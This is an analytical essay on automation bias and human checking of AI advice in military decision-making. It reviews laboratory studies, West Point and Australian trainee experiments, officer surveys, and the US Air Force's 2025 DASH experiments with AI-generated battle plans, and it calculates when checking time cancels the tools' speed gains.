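Giving participants reasons made them better at both accepting sound plans and rejecting wrong ones. Information about uncertainty did not significantly change how often they accepted sound plans, but it raised the rejection of wrong ones by 14 percentage points. Participants did not take longer to decide or report a higher workload. Someone who accepted every top recommendation would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time. Based on the rates in the table, participants who saw only the plan were right about 68 per cent of the time, and those who saw everything were right about 86 per cent of the time.

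These large gains depend on an agent that was wrong very often. The last column applies the expected-value rule for a single check, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and that checking uses no time or other resources. Under these assumptions, review helps only when the agent's error rate exceeds *f*/(*d* + *f*), where *f* is the share of sound plans that people reject and *d* is the share of wrong plans that they reject. With the fullest display, *f* is 0.11 and *d* is 0.81, so the threshold is 12 per cent. If the agent were wrong only 5 per cent of the time and people kept rejecting plans at the same rates, they would choose correctly in about 89 per cent of missions, compared with 95 per cent if they accepted every plan.

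People would probably reject fewer plans from a more reliable agent. Accepting a bad military plan also usually does more harm than replacing a good one with the runner-up, and if it does ten times as much harm, the break-even error rate falls to about 1.3 per cent. Either way, a headquarters needs to know how often its staff reject sound advice.

The results of other experiments agreed only in part. Bhaskara describes one by Wright and colleagues in which an agent proposed changes to a convoy's route. Participants accepted fewer wrong proposals when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. Most of this improvement disappeared when the display also gave the time of the report on which the reason was based, apparently because participants were unsure how to interpret it. Selkowitz and colleagues found that showing predicted outcomes helped people understand what an autonomous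 squad member was doing, but the benefit was no longer clear when the display also showed uncertainty.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a base-defence task and much the same three transparency levels as Mercado's team. They too found better decisions and better-calibrated trust without a significant rise in perceived workload, but their participants took longer to respond. They considered the delay minor, which seems fair for a staff planning tomorrow's patrols, but it might matter more to a Patriot crew with a minute to decide. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that researchers still needed to find out whether time pressure would weaken the benefits of transparency.

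Mercado's experiment also favored the agent because the information supporting its recommendations was always accurate, even when a recommendation was wrong. Operators could accept the stated reasons as true and check only for what the agent had left out.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Many other experiments found that explanations did little to reduce over-reliance or even increased it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by proposing that people engage with an explanation only if it seems worth the trouble. Romeo and Conti (2025) report in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that the study involved 731 people and a maze-solving task, and that participants valued easy explanations more when the task was hard.

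A person who receives an answer with an explanation can accept the answer, do the whole task themselves, or use the explanation to check it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so the explanation changes behaviour only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the expected gain, and easier than doing the task.

Suppose the suggested answer to a maze has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, a check would always reveal an error, and the person would spend up to 100 seconds to avoid a mistake. Checking is then worth up to 20 seconds of effort. If the maze takes a minute to solve, the person will accept the answer without solving it themselves. A written explanation that takes 40 seconds to follow will not change that, but a route drawn on the maze that takes ten seconds to trace makes checking worthwhile. If anybody can solve the maze in ten seconds, the drawn route adds little, because people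 would have checked without it.

This helps explain why researchers disagree about whether explanations work, since the explanations they tested took very different amounts of effort to use. For example, in a study of personnel selection with 1,403 participants, Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations added to people's mental load and made the information harder to process.

Even when advice is quick to check, people can miss its errors. Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 psychiatrists to choose antidepressants and found that overly simple explanations were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the software. The maps improved accuracy only when the software's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists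 concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. A heatmap is quick to read, but it shows where the software found something, not whether the finding is correct.

A planning staff can apply the same test to the explanations it receives. If a plan includes the distances and fuel use behind a convoy's timetable, an officer can check the timetable with simple arithmetic. If the explanation is that a route "avoids enemy positions", the officer has to find out where the enemy is, which may take as long as choosing a route without the system's help.

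### Making people decide first

Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in 2021 with 199 people who chose substitutes for food ingredients. One showed AI advice only on request, another made participants wait for it, and the third made them answer first, then showed the advice and let them revise their answer.

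Romeo and Conti report that these forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice significantly more than displays with explanations or uncertainty estimates did. When the advice was right, the two approaches performed about equally well. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained the most from the forcing designs, but participants preferred and trusted the simpler displays. An army that chose tools by staff preference would therefore risk buying the less effective ones.

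Romeo and Conti see an apparent contradiction between Buçinca's finding that extra mental effort helps and Vasconcelos's argument for easy explanations, and treat it as a tension between simplicity and detail. The cost-benefit account can accommodate both, because an easy explanation reduces the effort of checking, while a forcing design prevents people from accepting an answer without effort.

The evidence is more mixed on whether to show advice before or after people make their own judgment. In studies of 80 and 160 participants, Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's assessment first were significantly more likely to go along with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues studied 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Advice given first improved the doctors' diagnostic accuracy, but wrong advice also influenced them more. When the doctors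 decided first, some stuck too firmly to their own view, while others became too trusting after the AI agreed with them.

Deciding first also takes time. In a 40-person experiment by Cao and colleagues, giving participants less time for the final decision made them rely more on the AI, even though they had already looked at the problem themselves. Giving them more time for that first look encouraged them to trust their own judgment.

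An officer who has to label a vehicle can look at it before reading the software's label, which takes a few seconds and seems well worth the time. A staff that needs a plan would have to write its own to decide independently, so the tool would save no time. Before opening the software's proposal, the staff could instead write down the facts that would rule a plan out. This would preserve some independence and take much less time, although these experiments did not test it.

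*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reader may not prevent it. A later hiring experiment gives some reason to soften the conclusion about instructions. In *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) gave 93 people an AI dashboard for choosing job candidates. They warned one group about system errors, told another that it was responsible for the decision, and gave a third neither message.

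The warned group averaged 74 seconds and 22 clicks in the detailed view, compared with 48 seconds and 12 clicks in the control group. But it spent less time on the level above, 121 seconds compared with 234, so the warning seems to have changed where people looked more than how long. Individuals also varied widely. The message about responsibility had no significant effect on checking, which is discouraging for armed forces that rely on reminding officers who is accountable.

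### Unchecked answers from language models

Romeo and Conti's review of research up to April 2025 covers 35 journal studies, 11 in healthcare and five in national security, with 19,774 participants in total. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that the most promising remedy is to get users to verify advice themselves. Many of the systems in these studies gave a label, a score or a prediction, whereas a language model can add several paragraphs of confidently worded argument.

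Doctors have followed language models' advice when it was wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 article, cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used a state-of-the-art language model for diagnosis. It is less clear whether the bias is stronger than with older software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern because fluent language can convey more confidence than an answer deserves, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. A direct test would give similar people the same wrong answer, either as a bare label or with a fluent justification, and count how many in each group accept it.

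The earlier experiments give grounds for concern. Romeo and Conti note that longer explanations tend to seem more plausible, whatever their merits. A language model's justification is easy to read but can be hard to verify, since each factual claim may need its own check. Mercado's operators could rely on the agent's supporting information, but a language model can fabricate its reasons as well as its conclusions. An officer who finds no flaw in the argument for a plan has not yet checked the facts behind it.

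### From the laboratory to a command post

The best reason to think these results apply beyond students and online workers is that experienced professionals make similar errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

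The effect is unlikely to be the same size outside the laboratory. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying Dratsch's figures directly to medical practice, partly because the software was simulated. Its suggestions were wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, and Mercado's agent was wrong in 37.5 per cent of missions. A military tool that failed so often would probably lose its users' trust quickly, while errors from a much better tool might be harder to notice. Laboratory sessions are also short. Parasuraman's participants became less vigilant within about 20 minutes, and a watch in an operations room lasts for hours.

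Professionals can also accept or reject advice based on their own judgment, with little regard for the system's reliability. Selten and colleagues (2023) gave 124 police officers scenarios involving a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing, and found no evidence of automation bias. The officers tended to follow recommendations that fitted their own judgment, which Romeo and Conti classify as confirmation bias. Military education may reduce bias somewhat, since West Point cadets showed less bias than comparable members of the public in the experiment by Kahn and her co-authors.

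Romeo and Conti found little support for the assumption that officers will check more carefully than students because lives are at stake, and concluded that risk was not a significant influence on automation bias. In one of the studies they reviewed, Sato and colleagues had 40 people work with a warning system that was only 70 per cent reliable. Those in the high-risk condition trusted it more, particularly when they were busy. Laboratory risk is a weak imitation of combat, so this evidence is not conclusive, but it gives commanders no grounds to assume that high stakes can replace time and a usable way to check.

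Duan and colleagues (2024) studied 45 people who examined reconnaissance photographs with what they believed was an AI teammate. Participants tended to carry the trust they had learned with one AI system over to the next, which people do not normally do with human colleagues. Staff who have used a reliable route-finding tool for months may therefore trust a new planning tool more than its record justifies.

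## Experiments on accepting AI advice: aircraft identification and simulated combat

People also judge a new system by what they already know or believe about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured the effect of this background in a military task with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues reused the design of that study, published in a journal in 2024, in their West Point experiment. Both studies count how often people change their answer after receiving advice, a simple measure that is hard to interpret.

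### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed them three features to compare: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed five easier test rounds and five harder ones. They had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, depending on the difficulty, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In the harder rounds one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not always identify the aircraft even if they looked carefully.

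After participants gave their first answer, an adviser offered its own identification. Participants read that the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" on such aircraft or was still in testing. They then kept or changed their answer. In one of the nine conditions, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

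Horowitz and Kahn also randomised whether the advice was right. Four of the nine conditions offered correct advice and four offered incorrect advice, and the summary statistics suggest that all nine came up about equally often. The advice was therefore right about half the time, however the screen described it, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Participants could not have known this, because they received feedback only during practice. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a claim of reliability, not to reliability itself. It was reasonable for participants to switch their answer because the adviser was described as well tested, even though that description was misleading.

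### A little knowledge of AI

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested, and about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The human adviser was more persuasive than the AI when both were described as well tested, but less persuasive when both were described as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a half-trained person.

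Horowitz and Kahn measured background in AI by combining familiarity with AI, experience of using it and performance on two quiz questions. With other factors held constant, people with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer on an AI's advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent at middle levels of background and fell to 16 per cent at the highest. They interpret this as algorithm aversion among novices, automation bias among people with a little knowledge, and a better balance among the well informed. They compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

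The curve alone does not justify those labels. It counts switches to both right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether a rate of 25 per cent is too high or 20 per cent too low. The novices labelled averse switched more often than the experts labelled balanced. The upper end of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

An additional analysis offers better evidence that a background in AI helps. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches prompted by the AI that led to the right answer rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. Since the advice was right only half the time, participants with more AI background must have had some ability to tell good advice from bad. General ability or education could explain part of this.

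People's skill at the task also affected how they used advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time when an AI advised them, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. The perfect scorers followed a well-tested AI about 20 per cent of the time and one still in testing 16 per cent of the time. The weakest participants made no such distinction, and the description of the AI's testing made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI. An army that publishes a system's test results to win over sceptical staff may therefore mainly influence people who were already open to it.

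### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They thought pressure to decide quickly might make future officers rely on AI, but training in military technology might make them more careful with it. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

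| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed the first answer, all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, after adjusting for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |

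Elsewhere in the paper, Kahn and her co-authors give switching rates of 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, without explaining why these differ from 14 and 23 per cent. Cadets switched less than the public in both sets of figures.

The percentages in the third and fourth rows appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, the expected number of such rounds is 1,560, close to the published 1,592. For cadets the expected number is 524, close to the published 516. If half of the advice was wrong, the public followed about 18 per cent of the wrong advice and the cadets about 8 per cent. These figures agree well with the adjusted estimates in the last row.

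The figures for correct advice are less useful. Kahn and colleagues treat them as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But if half the advice was correct, the cadets' 229 cases make up almost nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice. Many of these cadets had probably already identified the aircraft correctly, so the advice matched their answer and they had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. It also appears to count people who rejected no advice, so it is poor evidence that either group was averse to algorithms.

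### Skill at the task or calibrated trust

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated. The cadets were misled less often, but they were also much better at identifying aircraft. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, which is barely better than guessing in a task with two possible answers.

Suppose a cadet and a member of the public both believe that the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and that its errors are unrelated to their own. When the AI contradicts the member of the public, who is right 52 per cent of the time, there is a 68 per cent chance that the AI is correct. When it contradicts the cadet, who is right 77 per cent of the time, the chance is only 41 per cent. Only the member of the public should therefore switch, although both trust the AI equally. One would expect cadets to switch less often than the public even if the two groups had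 the same trust in AI.

The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. Practice accuracy did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice after adjustment for the other factors. This counts against skill as the whole explanation, although accuracy on five untimed aircraft is a rough measure of how well someone identifies one in seconds. AI background had no significant effect either, which is some evidence against the idea that the cadets' AI education protected them. The analysis did not adjust for nationality, and the public came from nine countries.

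A rough estimate from the published totals suggests that the cadets used the advice better than the public did. It assumes that half the advice was right and that first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as those during practice. On these assumptions, when the advice contradicted their first answer, cadets accepted it about half the time if it was correct and about one time in ten if it was incorrect. The public accepted correct advice about a fifth of the time and incorrect advice about a third of the time. The figures depend heavily on the assumptions, but the cadets seem to have changed their answers mainly when they were wrong. They could have done this by comparing the wing with the guide, without knowing anything about AI.

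The cadets' response to the adviser's description is better evidence about trust itself. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, whereas the matched members of the public switched at almost the same rate whichever description they were given. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. In Lee and See's terms, the cadets' trust had better resolution, because it varied more with the adviser's claimed capability. This could not improve their accuracy in the experiment, because the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other. Adjusting trust in this way would help in a headquarters if the test reports were honest and covered the conditions at hand.

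The comparison also doesn't show what caused the cadets' advantage. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater AI background comes from wider exposure to AI tools between the two surveys. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the volunteers may have been more conscientious than the rest. West Point also selects its students, so they may have differed from other young people before their training began.

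Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) claims more than the study supports. The researchers did not test cadets before and after any training, and the adviser was an aircraft-identification algorithm, not a "mistaken chatbot" as the article describes it. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", although he saw such training as a way forward.

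Cadets are reasonable stand-ins for the junior personnel who would label an aircraft on a screen, but less suitable ones for a commander, who usually receives the label from someone else and must weigh it against everything else that is happening.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

In the aircraft studies, participants had to commit to an answer before receiving advice. But when an AI tool runs on a weapon's camera, its labels appear while the operator is still watching. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested this arrangement with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*).

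Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and controlled a simulated remote weapon with a mouse. They had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission in an area where civilians also carried weapons, and they could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one set of clips, a stranger in civilian or military clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past a colleague with a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels imitating the output of object-recognition software, either correct or incorrect, and others had none. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the rules of engagement and the laws of war.

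Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect in either set of clips. The object the stranger was holding mattered far more. If the researchers used an ordinary logit model, a standard choice for yes-or-no decisions, their results for the sharper cabin footage imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29 per cent of the time when it was a camera, so they usually fired on a person holding a camera. Accurate labels could have prevented many of these errors but did not detectably reduce them.

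Dobos and colleagues think the trainees relied on their own eyes, which may have felt more familiar and trustworthy than the software. They also note that the instructions warned participants that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. If so, a warning meant to prevent automation bias can also cause people to disregard good advice.

The study is too small to show that labels make no difference. In the sharper camera clips, given the margin of error, correct labels could have changed the rate of correct decisions from 29 per cent to anywhere between about 22 and 38 per cent. An improvement of nine percentage points would matter a great deal to the people being filmed. Labels could help less in the second set because trainees usually decided correctly without them. In the blurrier cabin footage, trainees without labels did somewhat worse than those with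 them, but the difference was not significant.

The Australian result is compatible with the high switching rates in the aircraft studies. The labels described something trainees could observe for themselves, while many members of the public were guessing and had little to lose by taking a second opinion. Other military participants have also made less use of AI than its critics fear. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which 2,015 Israeli personnel showed aversion to AI rather than automation bias.

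### What senior officers say they trust

There is less evidence about how senior officers behave, but Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked them what they would trust. The survey took place in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most of the officers were aged 36 to 55, and the US military will draw its future generals and admirals from such groups. They read descriptions of a hypothetical war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology against a powerful adversary, and rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale.

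The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and degree of human control, the number of civilians killed, and who regulated it. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature changes the average rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust in AI averaged 0.68 for intelligence collection and 0.66 for protection, both higher than for strikes. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. Officers also trusted AI more when it was not fully autonomous, when it contributed more to the mission and when international rules governed it.

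These preferences seem sensible, and they contradict the idea that officers defer to machines without thinking. The scores are also on the trusting side of the scale's midpoint. An earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), described service members as questioning the merits of working with AI in such a war. Officers can hold both views, since they may be willing to trust a precise, supervised system while doubting that the army will get one.

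Giving a rating of this kind is very different from deciding whether to accept a recommendation. The descriptions told officers how many civilians had died and how much the technology had contributed to the mission, which a commander learns only after making the decision. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the technology could be mounted on a ground, air or space platform, so some officers may have pictured a weapon rather than headquarters software.

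The West Point study also gives reason to doubt that attitudes closely predict reliance. Cadets scored 0.61 on the general index of trust in AI and the public scored 0.59, yet the cadets changed their answers much less often. Attitudes to AI also did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The two groups did differ sharply on whether AI is more accurate than humans. More cadets disagreed than agreed, by about 7 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by about 27 points. Asking officers whether AI would outperform them at a particular task may therefore be more informative than asking whether they trust it.

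### No option to take a longer look

The aircraft experiments by Kahn and colleagues measured errors of commission but not errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only if the adviser had offered an answer. Each participant also worked alone, without a superior waiting for an answer or a procedure for when to follow the software. Kahn and colleagues warn that an army could build over-reliance into its procedures even if its individual officers were well calibrated.

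A more basic omission is that participants could not delay a decision to check the AI's advice. Someone who doubted it could not take another ten seconds with the picture, ask for a second sensor or send the case to a colleague. The time limit was fixed, and in the harder rounds a longer look would not have revealed the hidden feature. The adviser aboard the *Vincennes*, by contrast, could have read the altitude on his console in a second or two. These experiments can show whether people accept advice when their information is fixed, but not whether they know when more information is worth a delay.

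A researcher could add that choice quite easily. Each extra second of waiting might show participants more of the aircraft but also bring it closer or reduce their score. If the adviser's real accuracy also varied, and participants received feedback on it, the researcher could see whether they waited longer when the advice was less reliable and stopped once further delay did more harm than good. Lushenko's survey could not test this because officers rated technologies and made no decisions about targets.

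The Australian simulation came closest because trainees chose both whether and when to fire, so they could keep watching for signs of hostile intent until the clip ended. However, waiting posed a risk only to simulated colleagues, and the published analysis covers whether each decision was correct, not how long the trainee waited.

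## AI-written battle plans in US Air Force and Army exercises, 2025

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas to see whether AI tools could speed up the work of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The tools proposed options and whole plans, which take longer to check than a label on an aircraft. The Air Force published figures for how fast the tools worked and some for how many of their plans were sound, but not for how long people took to check a plan. Without that last figure, a commander cannot tell how much time the tools save.

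The Air Force calls the series DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each two-week event, software teams wrote tools for a single step in the command process, and battle managers tried them in simulated combat.

| Experiment | Task for the tools | Software teams | Compared with | Results the Air Force reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | List the actions that are possible, permissible and desirable against a target or other object | Four companies, one military team | The same kind of staff without the tools, in a similar scenario | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions, errors on par with humans |
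| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon system for a target | Six companies, one military team | Human-only teams | Recommendations in under 10 seconds, 30 times as many options, accuracy on par with humans |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Write courses of action for problems that span several services | Six companies, one military team | Human-written courses of action | Best tool 97% viable in under a minute, humans 48% viable after about 19 minutes |

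Most of these figures come from press releases by Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing. The Air Force was therefore reporting on its own programme, and it gave headline results without the underlying data.

### Seven times faster with the first tools

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar but not identical one with the new tools. Their average decision time fell seven-fold, and the software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as the humans had alone.

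The seven-fold figure is the most useful speed result of the three experiments because it measures people and software working together, so it should include any time the battle managers spent checking. However, they always did the unassisted run first, so practice could explain some of the gain. Henley does not report how many people took part, how carefully they checked the software's answers or how many errors they caught.

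If the software had the same error rate as the humans but generated three times as many valid solutions, it also generated about three times as many invalid ones. This would add to the work of the people the Air Force wants to sort through the output. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the goal as an AI staff officer that drafts plans, not an AI commander that gives lethal orders.

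### Ten plans in eight seconds

The second experiment tested matching weapons to targets. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, described having to find a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link between them. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a battle manager recalls that this took about ten minutes without AI. The tools processed each tasking and returned a ranked list of options, often with reasons for the ranking.

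Major General Robert Claude told reporters in September 2025 that staff using traditional methods wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The AI tools therefore wrote about 400 times as many plans per minute.

But Claude added that the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. An officer would immediately notice a plan to send tanks on an air mission, but needs to know both the sensor and the forecast to catch a poor choice of sensor. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left developers no time to build in all the checks, and he expected later versions to make fewer errors.

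Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, sounds more favourable, reporting that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. Both accounts can be true, because Claude did not say how many of the human plans were viable. The release gives a validity figure for only one company, whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time. Changing a single algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. If the human teams also got about three in ten wrong, the software matched them, but a commander would still have had good reason to check its plans.

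The quantity of output makes such error rates harder to manage. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 1,800 of the 6,000 would be invalid. A human team with the same error rate and a thirtieth of the output would produce about 60 invalid solutions. Even at ten seconds each, one person would need almost 17 hours to check all 6,000. Nobody would do this, so in practice the software's ranking determines which solutions people look at.

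The published speeds also differ. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. By Claude's figures, the tools finished their whole batch 120 times faster than the staff did theirs. The two officers may have been timing different parts of the process, but neither explained what his figure covered.

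Some battle managers were also ill-equipped to check the tools' suggestions. The scenarios included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, and Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that he did not have the training to make full use of other services' systems. He saw this as a reason to want the software, since it could suggest options he would not have thought of, but those options would also be the hardest for him to check.

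### The break-even checking time

Claude's figures can be used to estimate when checking would cancel the speed of the tools. If we assume for now that checking a plan takes *t* seconds, whether a human or an AI wrote it, then writing and checking three human plans takes 960 + 3*t* seconds, and doing the same for ten AI plans takes 8 + 10*t* seconds. The totals are equal when 7*t* = 952, which gives *t* = 136 seconds.

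If checking a plan takes one minute, the staff finishes with the ten AI plans after about 10 minutes and with the three human plans after 19. If each check takes about two and a quarter minutes, both methods take almost 23 minutes. If each takes five minutes, the AI plans take 50 minutes and the human plans 31. Software that writes plans 400 times as fast as people can therefore slow a headquarters down when checks take longer than about two and a quarter minutes.

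The saving can disappear only because the staff checks seven extra plans. If it checks just three of the ten, the total time is 8 + 3*t* seconds, and it saves the full 952 seconds, or nearly 16 minutes, however long each check takes. If it checks *k* plans, where *k* is more than three, the saving disappears when *t* reaches 952/(*k* − 3) seconds.

| AI plans checked, out of ten | Checking time per plan at which the saving disappears |
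|---|---|
| 3 | Never |
| 4 | 952 seconds, about 16 minutes |
| 5 | 476 seconds, about 8 minutes |
| 7 | 238 seconds, about 4 minutes |
| 10 | 136 seconds |

The assumption of equal checking times probably favours the software. People who write a plan check parts of it as they go and can explain their reasoning to a colleague who has doubts. In the extreme case where human plans need no further check, using three AI plans stops saving time when each check takes more than 317 seconds, a little over five minutes. Several officers can share the checks and finish sooner, but the total work stays the same.

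The gain therefore depends heavily on how the staff narrows ten plans to three. Accepting the tool's own ranking is simplest, but an algorithm that leaves out the weather when it writes plans will probably leave it out when it ranks them, and a plan with the wrong sensor can rank first. A separate program could test every plan against fuel, range, weather and ammunition before anyone reads it. This would take the staff very little time, but the program could catch only the kinds of error its developers had thought of.

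Any filter can also discard the best plan. If only the seventh plan on the list avoids a hidden danger, a staff that reads just the first three will make an error of omission, and checking those three more carefully will not reveal it.

Ohlund described a similar division of labour in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. With a human in the loop, people help to prepare the decision. With a human on the loop, the computer makes, triages, prioritises and sequences all the recommendations, and a person makes some final decisions. The second arrangement saves more checking time because the machine does the filtering. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosts the experiments, said that a human will always make the final decision. That decision is a weaker safeguard if the human sees only the recommendations the software ranks highest.

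### The 97 per cent result and its caveats

In DASH-3 the tools had to write fuller plans. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, and the problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems could write plans in under a minute that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes. Evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable, meaning that they could be carried out and were tactically sound. Humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

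Ohlund gave several reasons not to read this as a general comparison of people and machines. He told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*) that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training by giving them an hour to solve problems involving several services. Most participants knew Air Force operations best. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, which were unfamiliar to everyone.

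Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. Under pressure, people often forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best tools retained all of it. However, developers at the company behind the 97 per cent result had prepared the material by hand, normalising the data, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form their algorithm could use. A human staff with similarly well-organised material might also have done better.

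The result is still relevant to war despite these conditions. Commanders will face unfamiliar problems under stress, and a tool that stores every missile's range could help them a great deal. But in war, developers may not have time to clean the data before the first plan is due. A fairer test would give both sides raw documents in some runs and prepared ones in others.

The 97 per cent figure is also for the best of several tools, chosen after the results were known, whereas the 48 per cent figure is for people in general. Henley gives no average for the other tools. The Air Force can reasonably look for the best product, but some of the winner's lead could be luck, particularly if each tool wrote few plans, so it would need to test the winner again on new problems.

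The experiment also gives little evidence of whether developers had fixed the weather errors that Claude described after DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so human organisers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield or delaying a flight. A tool could therefore score well and still choose a sensor that cannot see through cloud. Finney told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key focus of DASH-3, but Ohlund said in Henley's release that it was not a primary focus.

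Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use. As a rough illustration, suppose software did all 13 steps and got each right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected. About 67 per cent of final plans would be free of errors.

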